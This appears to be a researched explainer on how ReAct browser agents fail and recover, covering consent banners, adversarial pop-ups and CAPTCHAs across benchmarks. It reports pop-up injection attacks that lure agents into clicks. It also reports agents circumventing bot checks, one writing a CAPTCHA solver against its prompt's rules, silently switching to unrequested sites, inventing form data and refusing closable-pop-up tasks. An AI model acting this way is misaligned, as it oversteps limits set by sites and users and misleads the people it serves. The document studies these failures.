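# How ReAct-style browser agents fail, and how they recover

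## How a ReAct browser agent works and where it can fail

A browser agent is a program in which a language model operates a web browser on someone's behalf, opening pages, clicking, typing and reporting back. Most such agents work in a cycle in which the model reads the current page, writes a sentence or two of reasoning, picks an action, and then reads the resulting page. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the cycle its name, which combines "reasoning" and "acting". The software around the model, called the harness, turns each page into input the model can use, carries out the chosen action and enforces limits on the run.

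An agent usually chooses each action from a fixed set *A* that its environment accepts, such as "search" or "click". In 2022, Yao and colleagues made reasoning a kind of action too by enlarging the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is anything the model can put into words. A thought from *L* changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it is added to the text the model reads before its next choice. With PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, thoughts raised success from 45% to 71% on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Both figures come from the best of six prompts; ReAct averaged 57% across the six. On WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products, success rose from 30.1% to 40.0%, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

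### One task, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an agent to change the delivery address in an online shop to 18 Harbor Road, 60657. The first observation is the home page, which has a link labeled "Account". The model writes that address settings usually sit under the account and chooses to click that link. The harness clicks, waits for the page to load and returns the account page. Two clicks later the address form appears, which a text-based harness might render like this:

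```
[21] textbox "Street"  value: "4 Mill Lane"
[22] textbox "Postal code"  required  value: "60614"
[23] checkbox "Also use for billing"  checked
[24] button "Save address"
```

The model types the new street into element 21 and the new code into element 22, writes a thought about whether the customer wanted the billing address changed too, and presses element 24. The next page should show whether the save worked, with either a line reading "Address saved" or a red note beside the postal code. If the note appears, the model goes back to the field. If the confirmation appears, it stops and reports. The run takes eight or nine actions, and its trajectory is the full record from the first observation to the final answer. Harnesses usually cap the number of actions in a run, and this cap is called the step budget.

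### What the model receives and what it can do

A list like the one above is a shortened version of the DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's structured representation of the page, or of the accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers. BreakingWeb, the test suite behind *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), includes a typical text-based harness. At every step, the harness gives the model the user's instruction, the model's last action with any error message, the current web address, and a list of the visible, clickable elements, each with a short identifier. If the input would exceed the limit of 26,000 tokens (word fragments), the harness replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts.

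Other harnesses add a screenshot. In *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, the browser agents get a numbered element list and a screenshot with numbered marks. Charts and drawing-style editors don't appear in the accessibility tree, so the agent in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) takes a screenshot when it needs one and has a vision model produce an additional list of clickable regions. The length of the text also matters. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compares a detailed text version of the page with a shorter one that leaves out attributes such as "required". In the address form, that cut would remove the only sign that the postal code is compulsory.

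*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice matters by giving the same models 2,910 short tasks on menus, tables, sliders and similar components, changing only what the model received and how it specified where to act. GPT-5 mini solved 83.1% of the tasks with a screenshot plus the accessibility tree, but 48.9% when it had only the screenshot and had to supply coordinates. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with only the screenshot (83.8% against 81.5%), but on moderately cluttered pages it did worse that way (72.6% against 82.3%).

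The agent chooses from a short list of actions. The list in *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of enterprise software, is typical: click, type, hover, scroll, press a key, open a tab, go back, go forward, go to an address, switch page, do nothing, and stop. The model names an action and an element number, and the harness looks up that element's position on the screen and performs the action there. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes loops in which every action must pass format and policy checks before it runs. A harness can, for instance, block a click on a button labeled "delete" until a person confirms.

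### Where the loop breaks

The cycle can go wrong when the agent sees the page, when it chooses a step, when the harness executes that step, and when the agent decides to stop.

The model may miss a fact about the page. For example, a pop-up may cover the form, the element list may omit the "required" mark, or the model may read the wrong one of three similar tables placed side by side. Guan and colleagues automatically classified 8,864 failed runs from their traces and attributed 11.2% to a wrong target.

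An agent can read the page correctly and still make a bad choice, such as editing the billing address. In *WebSight*, Bhathal and Gupta (2025) traced 12 of their screenshot-only agent's 16 failures on 50 live-web tasks to the components that plan and reason, and three to the component that clicks. The sample is small and covers only one agent design.

Execution fails when the model names the right control but the action doesn't have the intended effect. For example, the button has moved, a menu closes before the selection registers, or a slider overshoots. These were the big categories in the ComponentBench sorting, with 20.2% of failures coming from sliders and similar controls that the agent could not set to the right value, and 19.9% from menus, editors or selections that disappeared too early. However, the shares depend on who labels the failures. When a language model labeled the failures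 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite alone, the share of wrong targets rose to 31.6%.

An agent can also stop too early or continue without making progress. Suppose it types the new address and finishes without pressing "Save address". The form shows Harbor Road, but the backend state, meaning what the shop's server has recorded, is still Mill Lane. If the agent then reports success, that is a false completion. Other runs get stuck in loops, and 55.8% of the failed ComponentBench runs ended in a repeated action. Guan and colleagues treat these loops as a symptom because they occurred at similar rates regardless of the underlying failure.

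An agent that notices a problem can retry, replan or hand over to a person. A retry repeats the failed action, which makes sense if the page was slow but risks a duplicate order if the action was clicking "Place order". Replanning changes the intended sequence of steps, and can include going back to an earlier point. In a handover, a person takes control of the browser, clears the obstacle and may return control to the agent.

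All of this depends on the agent noticing its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, some involving web browsing. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. Because the sample includes only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes.

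### Why small errors matter

Suppose a run needs *n* steps, all of them correct, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. The run then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step run succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its failed steps, the per-step success rate becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Repairing 80% of failed steps raises that rate from 95% to 99%, and the 20-step run then succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

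The same arithmetic gives the length of task an agent can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives that the chance of completing a task falls to *s* after about ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing a task of about 14 steps, and at 99% this rises to about 69 steps. The formula leaves out the steps needed for repairs, which also count against a step budget.

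Independence here means that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next step's chance of success. In real runs it does, sometimes raising that chance and sometimes lowering it.

An error can lead to more errors because it stays in the text the model reads. To isolate this effect, Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task, which was to look up words in a list and keep a running sum of their values. They then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the less accurate later turns became. This happened in larger models too, but not in models trained to reason at length before answering.

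But failures also cluster, which can make agents complete more long runs than the formula predicts. An agent that never erred on half of all websites and succeeded on 90% of steps on the other half would average 95% per step. It would complete 56% of 20-step runs, well above the predicted 36%. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in tasks that agents complete by sending requests directly to a web service, without a browser. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts a 35% completion rate for chains of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Part of this gap comes from grading, because a chain's score depends only on the last subtask and the earlier ones that later steps rely on. The rest is plausibly due to correlation between subtasks, since a model that handles the start of a task tends to handle the remainder.

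So the 36% and 82% figures are a baseline for thinking about repair, but a poor forecast for any particular agent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, takes the same view of independent compounding. It adds that long runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict.

### Does the written reasoning help?

Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, doubt that ReAct's thoughts explain its results. They altered the worked examples in ReAct's prompts for AlfWorld and WebShop. On AlfWorld, GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded 27.6% of the time with thoughts between the actions, 34.3% with no thoughts, 30% with a placebo ("take a deep breath") and 46.6% with all the thoughts moved to the front. A 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 26.7% with thoughts and 70% without. The choice of examples mattered far more. When both examples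 in the prompt showed a different kind of chore from the one being tested, no model exceeded 6.6%. They conclude that the models were imitating examples nearly identical to the task.

The evidence against the 2022 recipe is strong but has gaps. Claude 3 Opus is a counterexample, scoring 56.6% with thoughts, 43.3% without them and 30% with the placebo. Every WebShop score was 8% or lower, too close to zero to support a ranking. GPT-4o scored zero on AlfWorld because it added explanations around its actions that the simulator could not accept, so some of these scores probably reflect formatting. The study also did not test any reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

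Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, did. Their framework, LaRMA, put ordinary and reasoning models through the same two environments, with and without ReAct's written thoughts:

| Model | ALFWorld, thoughts | ALFWorld, none | WebShop, thoughts | WebShop, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 78.2% |
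| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6% | 83.6% | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 83.6% | 80.0% | 78.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 89.1% | 94.6% | 76.4% | 89.1% |

Each score in the table comes from 55 tasks, so a seven-point gap is four tasks. Still, three of the four models did better at shopping without the thoughts, which supports the critics on the task most relevant to browser agents. A second test by Zhou and colleagues helps answer the critics. When they removed the worked examples, GPT-4o's score on ALFWorld fell from 89.1% to 5.5%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell only to 63.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 70.9%. Reasoning learned in training seems to replace much of what the examples supplied. A model trained this way also still reasons when ReAct's thoughts are removed, so the table is weak evidence about whether reasoning itself is useful.

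Reasoning can also make an agent perform worse. Zhou and colleagues saw reasoning models write out several future actions with imagined results, without waiting for the real ones. A browser agent that does this acts on pages it has never loaded. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that in simulated physical environments, thinking helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus perceive and plan but made them worse at precise movement.

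The LaRMA experiments also tested Reflexion, in which the model writes a critique of its attempt and tries again, here for up to five rounds. GPT-4o's WebShop score rose from 81.8% to 98.2%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 78.2% to 98.2%. Some of that gain must come from having more attempts. Failed attempts can also do more harm on a live account than in a simulated store, because a mistake such as saving a wrong address remains when the agent tries again.

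### The loop in 2026

Agents in 2026 mostly keep the ReAct cycle without the 2022 prompt. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAct as the default for web agents and says newer designs add a high-level plan, workflows saved from past successes, and summaries of long histories. A model still picks or interprets each action based on the live page. Some harnesses allow several actions per turn. Browser-use, a popular open-source framework, allows up to four, so the model may not read the page between clicks.

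Piet and colleagues want to abandon the ReAct cycle for most web tasks, mainly because text planted on a page can steer an agent that reads before every action. They would have the model write a complete program, then run it without replanning. By their analysis, 81% of the tasks in WebArena, a standard benchmark, would suit a fixed program, although they did not build an agent to test this. Such a program needs a trustworthy, complete set of commands for each website, which most websites do not offer.

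## Obstructed page elements: the consent-banner experiment on the BBC site

An obstructed element is a button, link, field or piece of text covered by something else on the page, such as a cookie banner, an advertisement or a dialog. *GUI-Robust* (2025), a dataset based on 5,318 sessions of people using websites and desktop programs, includes advertising pop-ups and cookie dialogs among seven common disruptions. People usually close these pop-ups and dialogs without much thought, but a banner can end a browser agent's run.

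### Why the click fails

Suppose an agent needs the day's culture headlines from a news site, and a privacy banner fills the middle of the window. The DOM holds the whole page, including the "Culture" link beneath the banner, so a text-based harness may list the link as element 14 with no sign that anything covers it. When the model chooses element 14, the harness aims the click at a point inside the link's rectangle, normally its center. The browser delivers the click to the topmost element at that point, which is the banner, so the headlines don't open.

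Automation tools try to detect obstructions before clicking. Many harnesses control the browser with Playwright, a Microsoft library whose documentation page *Auto-waiting* lists five conditions for an ordinary click. The target must match exactly one element, and that element must be visible, stable, enabled and able to receive the click. "Visible" only means that the element has a nonzero size and that the page's styling doesn't hide it, so a link under a banner passes. "Stable" means that its position and size stay the same for two consecutive animation frames. Only the last check detects the banner, because Playwright looks up which element would get a click at the chosen point. If that element is the banner, Playwright waits, and the action fails with a timeout error if the banner is still there at the time limit.

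Some actions skip this check. Playwright will fill a text field that is visible, enabled and editable, even if something covers it. An agent can therefore complete a whole form beneath a banner and be blocked only when it tries to click "Submit". Programmers can also turn the check off for clicks with the "force" option. Clicks can also fail without raising an error. One user reported on GitHub that a Playwright test passed although the click never happened, and that accepting the consent pop-up first solved the problem.

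Other faults can look much the same to the agent. ChromeDriver's *Clicking issues*, a help page for Google's tool for controlling Chrome, describes elements that move just before the click, and elements that scroll into view but end up under a fixed overlay. Element numbers can also change between snapshots of the page, so number 10 might belong to "Cancel" in one and to "Delete" in the next. The agent in *Building Browser Agents* therefore adds the snapshot number to each element number, so that 1:10 means element 10 in snapshot 1, and its harness rejects any action that refers to an old snapshot.

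Consent banners often come from an outside supplier and load in a frame, which is a separate document embedded in the page. If the harness reads only the main document, the model gets no number for the "Accept" button, even when the button is visible in a screenshot. A custom dropdown built from plain boxes can also cause trouble. It may not respond to the browser's command for selecting an option, in which case the agent has to click it open and then click the option.

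### How BrowserArena found the problem

In *BrowserArena* (October 2025), Anupam, Brown and colleagues looked for common agent failures on the live web. On their platform, a user enters a task and two randomly chosen models attempt it, both running in the browser-use framework. The user then votes for the better result, so the tasks need no answer key. The study kept 109 tasks from 98 paid participants.

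The participants also reviewed both agents' trajectories step by step. The model had written down a goal at each step, and the participant either marked the step as correct or explained what had gone wrong.

To find patterns in this feedback, the researchers had GPT-4o write short true-or-false descriptions of each record, contrasting it with five others to make the descriptions specific. They grouped the 872 descriptions by similarity, then selected the groups that best helped a small language model reconstruct the original feedback. A second tool, Docent, found similar failures.

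Anupam and colleagues chose three problems from these groups for closer study: CAPTCHAs (tested on Expedia), going straight to a web address instead of searching, and pop-up banners. Banners were far from the most common problem. In the coarsest grouping, 12 of 218 feedback records (5.5%) involved failures to handle cookie consent.

### The BBC test

For the banner test they chose bbc.com, which reliably showed their agents a privacy banner. GPT-4.1 wrote 80 tasks, all of them lookups, such as finding the day's top ten headlines. Five models attempted every task. Then o4-mini, which was also one of the five, read each trajectory and recorded whether the agent had found a banner, whether it had closed it, and whether it said it had completed the task. Converted from percentages into numbers of tasks out of 80, the results were:

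| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it | Marked the task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 14 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 73 | 13 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (no screenshots) | 0 | 0 | 43 |

The four models that received screenshots noticed the banner in 275 runs but closed it in only 35, so the difficulty for most of them was closing it.

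DeepSeek-R1 cannot process images, so it worked from the element list alone. It never mentioned a banner, yet it marked more than twice as many tasks complete as any other model. Anupam and colleagues conclude that an agent needs vision to detect the banner, and that R1 could not tell that its task was unfinished while the banner stayed open. They go further in their abstract, writing that R1 "consistently misleads users about pop-up banner closure".

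### Were the completion marks false?

The data don't support that charge. By o4-mini's count, R1 never noticed or closed a banner, so the completion marks refer to the lookup, which doesn't require closing the banner. The banner hides headlines on the screen but leaves them in the DOM, and browser-use gives every model an action that extracts a page's content. An agent that reads the headlines this way and reports them correctly has done what the user asked.

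R1 may also have invented some of its answers. The scores don't show whether it did, because o4-mini counted a task as complete whenever the agent reported completing it. Anupam and colleagues do not report checking the answers against the BBC's pages.

The other models' results also suggest that closing the banner and finishing the task were separate matters. o4-mini marked 19 tasks complete but closed only 13 banners, so it marked at least six complete without closing one. Llama 4 closed 14 banners but marked only three tasks complete, so in at least 11 runs it closed the banner without marking the task complete. Some failures may be due to the tasks themselves. One of the examples given to GPT-4.1 asked for all the headlines from three days earlier in one section, which the site might not show to anyone. Without comparison runs on a banner-free version of the site, there is no way to tell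 how many failures the banner caused.

The claim about vision is also uncertain. R1 was the only model without screenshots, so its result could be due to the missing images or to other differences between the models. Running o4-mini with and without screenshots, and checking its answers, would be a fairer test. R1 had the highest rating of the five models on the 109 user-submitted tasks, so lacking images can't have been a severe handicap there, unless voters were rewarding answers that only sounded right.

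Using o4-mini as the judge makes these results somewhat less certain. It had only the trajectories, not the browser, so an agent counted as noticing a banner only if its trajectory showed it. In a separate check on 25 user-submitted tasks, o4-mini's choice of the better agent matched the original human votes only 58% of the time. Detecting a mention of a banner is easier, but the study reports no human check of the banner labels.

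A single site is also a narrow basis for conclusions about banners. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested agents on a page with a cookie dialog that blocked it until the visitor made a choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each accepted the dialog in all ten trials, and GPT-4o accepted it in eight. On the BBC site, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the banner in all 80 runs but closed it in only six. Something about that banner or the harness, possibly a frame, probably got in the way.

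Accepting everything clears a consent banner, but it also makes a privacy choice that belongs to the user. None of the three models tested in *Machine-Readable Ads* opened the detailed settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each accepted a cookie notice in all ten trials, even though it sat at the foot of the page and blocked nothing.

### The cost of pop-ups

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that the BBC test lacks, running each task on a clean version of a site and on one where pop-ups interrupt the work. It has 149 tasks across ten websites built for the study. The models received screenshots and the page's HTML. Each score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field correctly.

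GPT-5.2's score fell from 55.5% on the clean sites to 39.8% with pop-ups, Claude Opus 4.5's from 55.0% to 42.3%, and o4-mini's from 61.4% to 50.3%. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in both versions, averaging 7.0 steps on the clean sites and 9.7 with pop-ups. All eight models in the study scored lower with pop-ups than in a third version, where each action had a 35% chance of failing.

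Newer models still have trouble with disrupted pages. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, six running GPT-5.5 and one running Claude Opus 4.8, against 42 kinds of disturbance, including pop-ups over controls. The share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts fell by between 13.8% and 78.6%, depending on the framework, relative to runs without disturbances. These figures combine all the disturbances, so they don't show how much pop-ups contributed. Each run was also limited to ten steps, which left little room for extra steps.

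### Blocked elements in bug reproduction

Obstruction can also come from sources other than banners and advertisements. Zhang, Pei and Papadakis presented REBUG, an agent that reads a software bug report and carries out the reported steps in a browser, in *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (August 2026). They tested it on 667 reports from four open-source web applications. With GPT-5 mini, it succeeded in about half of its runs.

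Two of the researchers labeled the failures, using the trajectories and REBUG's own summaries. One category, "element grounding or interaction blocked", dominated in all four projects:

| Application | Failure labels | Blocked or wrongly located elements |
|---|---|---|
| Metabase | 86 | 60.5% |
| NocoDB | 84 | 64.3% |
| Ghost | 118 | 72.0% |
| n8n | 92 | 73.9% |

These shares overstate how often something covered the target. The category also includes hidden elements, stale references, pages that changed during the run, and cases where the agent couldn't find the right control. Failures without an explanatory note went into it by default, which may have inflated it further. The researchers ran their own copies of the applications, so the overlays were probably mostly the programs' own dialogs and menus. The researchers cite frequent dialogs and nested menus as one reason n8n was difficult.

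Even so, the study shows that a single control the agent could not operate was sometimes enough to make a run fail. With GPT-5 mini, 82% to 92% of REBUG's individual actions worked, depending on the application, and a typical run took about 30 actions.

### Recovering from a blocked click

When a click fails with a bare timeout error, the model can't tell whether the "Culture" link is missing, slow to load or covered. If the harness reports it as "not found", the model may go looking for another link. Yet the browser's automation tools often know exactly what happened. An error message that barancev, a Selenium user, posted in a 2017 Firefox bug report names the target, the point of the click and the element on top. A harness can pass this information on using the agent's own element numbers, together with a fresh snapshot:

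```
error: click on [14] link "Culture" failed; [31] covers it
[31] dialog "Your privacy"
[32] button "Accept all"
[33] button "Reject all"
```

The model can now press element 33, check in the next snapshot that the dialog is gone, and then click the link.

*Building Browser Agents* proposes this kind of recovery. Its harness returns a descriptive error and a new snapshot, and its prompt instructs the model never to retry the same action twice. The model should work out why the action failed and try a fundamentally different approach, such as another element, tool or order of steps. If the second approach also fails, it should reconsider the goal. One alternative to clicking is to press Tab and then Enter, which can sometimes activate a button.

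Taken literally, the rule against repeating an action is too strict. Once the dialog is gone, the agent should click "Culture" again, even though it has already tried that. ChromeDriver's help page also recommends waiting or clicking again when the target has moved. A better rule would forbid repeating an action only while the page remains unchanged, with an exception for temporary faults.

The evidence for the rule is thin. *Building Browser Agents* includes no run without it. The paper's agent solved 45 of the 53 challenges (about 85%) in WebGames, a set of browser puzzles, while the best agent tested by the benchmark's developers solved about 50%. But the two systems differed in their tools, their prompts and how they presented the page. The paper's author, Aram Vardanyan, also founded the company behind the agent.

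REBUG provides some indirect evidence that clear error messages help. After each action, its harness reports blocked clicks and missing elements to the model. With GPT-5 mini, REBUG beat browser-use by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the application. Most of that lead came from a separate stage that prepares files and data the bug reports assume already exist. Without this stage, the lead is 4 to 7 points, and better feedback is only one of several differences that could explain it. Blocked or wrongly located elements were still the largest category of failure, so clear error messages leave much of the problem unsolved.

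### Pop-ups designed to mislead

An agent that clicks whatever blocks the page is easy to trick. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) found that agents clicked adversarial pop-ups added to two standard test environments 86% of the time on average. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not help.

A year later, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) reported in *WAREX* that agents typically handled harmless pop-ups correctly when there was a close button. The researchers then added a pop-up reading "Click ACCEPT to claim FREE bitcoin" to 112 tasks. GPT-4o clicked the button in 97% of the tasks, GPT-OSS in 98% and Qwen2.5-VL in 87%. The click led to an unrelated prank site, where some agents carried on with their task, including one that searched the site for a laptop.

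The design of the pop-up affects such figures. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) argues that earlier tests gave biased results because they used fixed pop-ups that the agent often could not dismiss. Its own pop-ups refer to what is on the screen and offer one button to accept the false claim and another to reject it. An attack counts as successful only if the agent presses the accept button.

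In June 2026, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested five models on 45 shopping tasks. Their standard pop-up offered a 90% discount, and a language model tailored a second version to the user's goal. Each agent's prompt included either a brief warning that websites may be untrustworthy or a set of detailed rules, one of which said to treat pop-ups as unreliable. The table shows how often each model took the bait:

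| Model | Standard, warning | Standard, rules | Tailored, warning | Tailored, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 6% | 83% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 21% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 41% | 100% | 89% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% | 34% | 100% | 49% |

GPT-5.1 resisted these pop-ups almost completely, but on the checkout page it accepted a total inflated by 20% every time. The detailed rules helped the other four models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved much less than GPT-4o. The rules also often led GPT-4o to abandon the task over a pop-up that it could have closed.

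Separate defensive software can work better than instructions in the prompt. In November 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* reported tests of Qwen3-VL-8B on 234 pages with pop-ups. Without a defense, the model's first click landed inside the pop-up, but outside its close button, on 71.8% of pages. Four defenses cut that to between 0% and 7.3%. They worked less well on attack pages that the researchers designed themselves.

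## CAPTCHAs and bot checks: blocked tasks on Expedia and Zillow

A CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart) is meant to keep automated programs out. Older versions ask the visitor to read distorted letters or pick out pictures. Many sites now use bot checks that run in the background and may show no puzzle. They assess a visit using signs such as its network address, the browser's characteristics and how the visitor moves the mouse. Any visitor may press the button on a consent banner, but an agent that meets a CAPTCHA or bot check has to decide whether it should try to get through.

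### Why an agent gets stuck

Sometimes the agent can't solve the challenge. Anupam and colleagues point out that the pieces of a puzzle may not be clickable elements in the DOM, in which case a text-based harness can't give the model a numbered element to select. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) saw a browser-use agent find the right control and then fail to click it. A better model or harness could fix either problem.

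An agent's rules may also forbid it to try to pass a bot check. Fayolle and colleagues saw this mainly in agents running Claude models, which cited safety guidelines against getting around human-verification checks. Making such an agent more skilled doesn't help, so the user has to complete the check or do without the site.

In other cases the site blocks the session regardless of what the agent does. It may present no puzzle, or it may deny access even after the agent completes the required steps. When ChatGPT Agent encountered one background check in the same study, the page stayed in its "verifying" state indefinitely. Retrying from the same session is unlikely to get past these blocks.

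When a challenge reappears, the agent often can't tell whether it answered wrongly or the site had already rejected the session.

### The Expedia tasks

Anupam and colleagues ran their CAPTCHA test on Expedia, a travel site that reliably showed one to their agents. In the most detailed categories they had used to sort their 218 feedback records, CAPTCHA and verification failures appeared in 15 (6.9%).

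They built 20 of the 220 Expedia tasks from templates and had GPT-4.1 write the other 200. The tasks asked only for information, such as the cheapest hotel in Houston on certain dates. The five models from the BBC test attempted all of them. The researchers had drawn up a list of 14 tactics for avoiding the CAPTCHA, and o4-mini read each trajectory and marked the ones it found. Most of the tactics were ways of looking for another route to Expedia's pages, while one was to use a different website instead. Converted from percentages into numbers of tasks out of 220, the main results were:

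| Model | Searched for another link to Expedia | Switched to another website | Tactics used at least once, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 220 | 11 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 208 | 70 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 170 | 132 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 135 | 50 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 34 | 7 |

The models that differed most were o4-mini, which nearly always kept looking for a way into Expedia, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which went to another site in 60% of its runs.

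Anupam and colleagues suggest that o4-mini's wider range of tactics makes it better at getting around CAPTCHAs. Their data can't show this, because they did not measure whether any tactic opened the page or whether the agent found the answer. An agent may try 14 tactics because the first 13 failed. Many agents also start any task by searching for the site, so some of the 220 searches in the search column were probably ordinary navigation. o4-mini was again judging its own runs alongside the others.

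The switching column is easier to trust, since a visit to a competitor's site is easy to see in a trajectory. Whether switching was a mistake depends on what the agent told the user afterward. A hotel price from another site can be useful if the agent says where it came from, but it is a wrong answer if the agent presents it as Expedia's price. The 14 labels don't distinguish between these cases.

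### ClawBench: purchases, bookings and applications on live sites

A user may accept a hotel price from another source, but usually not a substitute for a particular apartment they want to apply for. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested agents on tasks that, like the apartment application, usually allow no substitute. The benchmark has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as ordering food, applying for a job or setting up a group poll.

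Running such tasks on real websites could place real orders. To prevent this, a person first completed each task, and the researchers identified the final web request that would commit it, such as the one that submits an order. When an agent sends that request, the harness saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site. All earlier requests go through, so the agent still encounters the site's real pages and bot checks. The harness intercepted the correct request in every human run.

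Each agent received a fictional user's personal details, a working email address and 30 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every run by comparing it with the human's run, including the contents of the saved request. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 93.5% of its own runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's.

| Model | Tasks completed, of 153 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 33.3% |
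| Qwen 3.5 | 40 | 26.1% |
| GLM-5 | 37 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29 | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 5 | 3.3% |

All eight models failed 68 of the tasks, and at least one model failed each of the others. People had completed every task, in a median time of under four and a half minutes. Zhang and colleagues had left out sites that require a phone code or a government ID, so the benchmark omits some of the strictest checks.

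The ranking is a poor measure of how well each model handles bot checks. GPT-5.4's median run contained four browser actions and no web requests, so at least half of its runs ended before the agent could have encountered a bot check.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers read a sample of 26 of its 102 failed runs and labeled what went wrong. Some runs received more than one label:

| Cause of failure | Runs |
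|---|---|
| Bot check | 8 |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong product or version | 4 |
| Endless loop on a changing page | 3 |
| Made up information for a form | 2 |

Bot checks lead the list by only one run, so a different sample could easily have put early stopping first. But bot checks also blocked agents on Zillow, Instacart, Indeed, ZipRecruiter, Sixt and RoomSketcher in tasks that no model completed.

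Blocked agents also tend to waste effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 browser actions in failed runs and 64 in successful ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repeated attempts at bot checks. On Overleaf, a document-editing site, the model used up its time writing a program to solve the CAPTCHA, although the prompt prohibited scripts.

### The Zillow run

One ClawBench task was to find a one-bedroom apartment in downtown Toronto on Zillow for under $3,500 a month and submit a rental application. GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, opened the site and got a dialog asking it to press and hold a button to confirm it was human.

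The agent tried this, but the dialog stayed open. It then went straight to the rentals page, but Zillow denied it access. By turn 19 it understood the problem, writing that the verification was "not something I can easily bypass through automated interactions", yet it kept trying. At turn 33 it noted that the check was designed to detect and block automated interactions, and in the same turn made another automated attempt, which had no effect.

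GLM-5 then switched to "a different rental website", viewit.ca, which had no bot check. It typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and went idle. The run ended after 41 turns and almost 12 minutes, with no application submitted on either site.

In the reasoning step of the ReAct loop, the model read the page correctly and described its problem accurately, but this didn't change what it did next. More than half of the run came after turn 19, by which point the agent already had good reason to stop and tell the user that Zillow was blocking it.

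The test gave the agent little encouragement to report that it was blocked. Zhang and colleagues' prompt instructed agents to complete the task autonomously, without asking for confirmation. It allowed them to stop if they lacked necessary personal information, but included no instruction about blocked sites. The scoring rules also count an unsolved CAPTCHA as a failure, so an honest report at turn 19 would still have scored zero.

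Moving to another site was still the wrong response, because the user had named Zillow. Agents in other ClawBench runs also switched sites, moving an Uber Eats order to DoorDash or SkipTheDishes. Switching also weakens the benchmark's protection against accidents, because the harness blocks only the final request that the researchers marked for each task and would not stop an order on a substitute site. Zhang and colleagues inspected 464 requests that looked as though they might commit an action, and found that none did.

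### Repeated attempts, refusals and detours

GLM-5 eventually changed its approach, but *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that never did. Its analysis covers more than 1.5 million lines of logs from a team of agents working on two sets of research questions. The browser agent, which ran on GPT-4.1, often responded to a CAPTCHA or an "access denied" page by clicking the verification button or refreshing. In over 180 cases, it used up its retries on a blocked site without trying another source, and the task failed.

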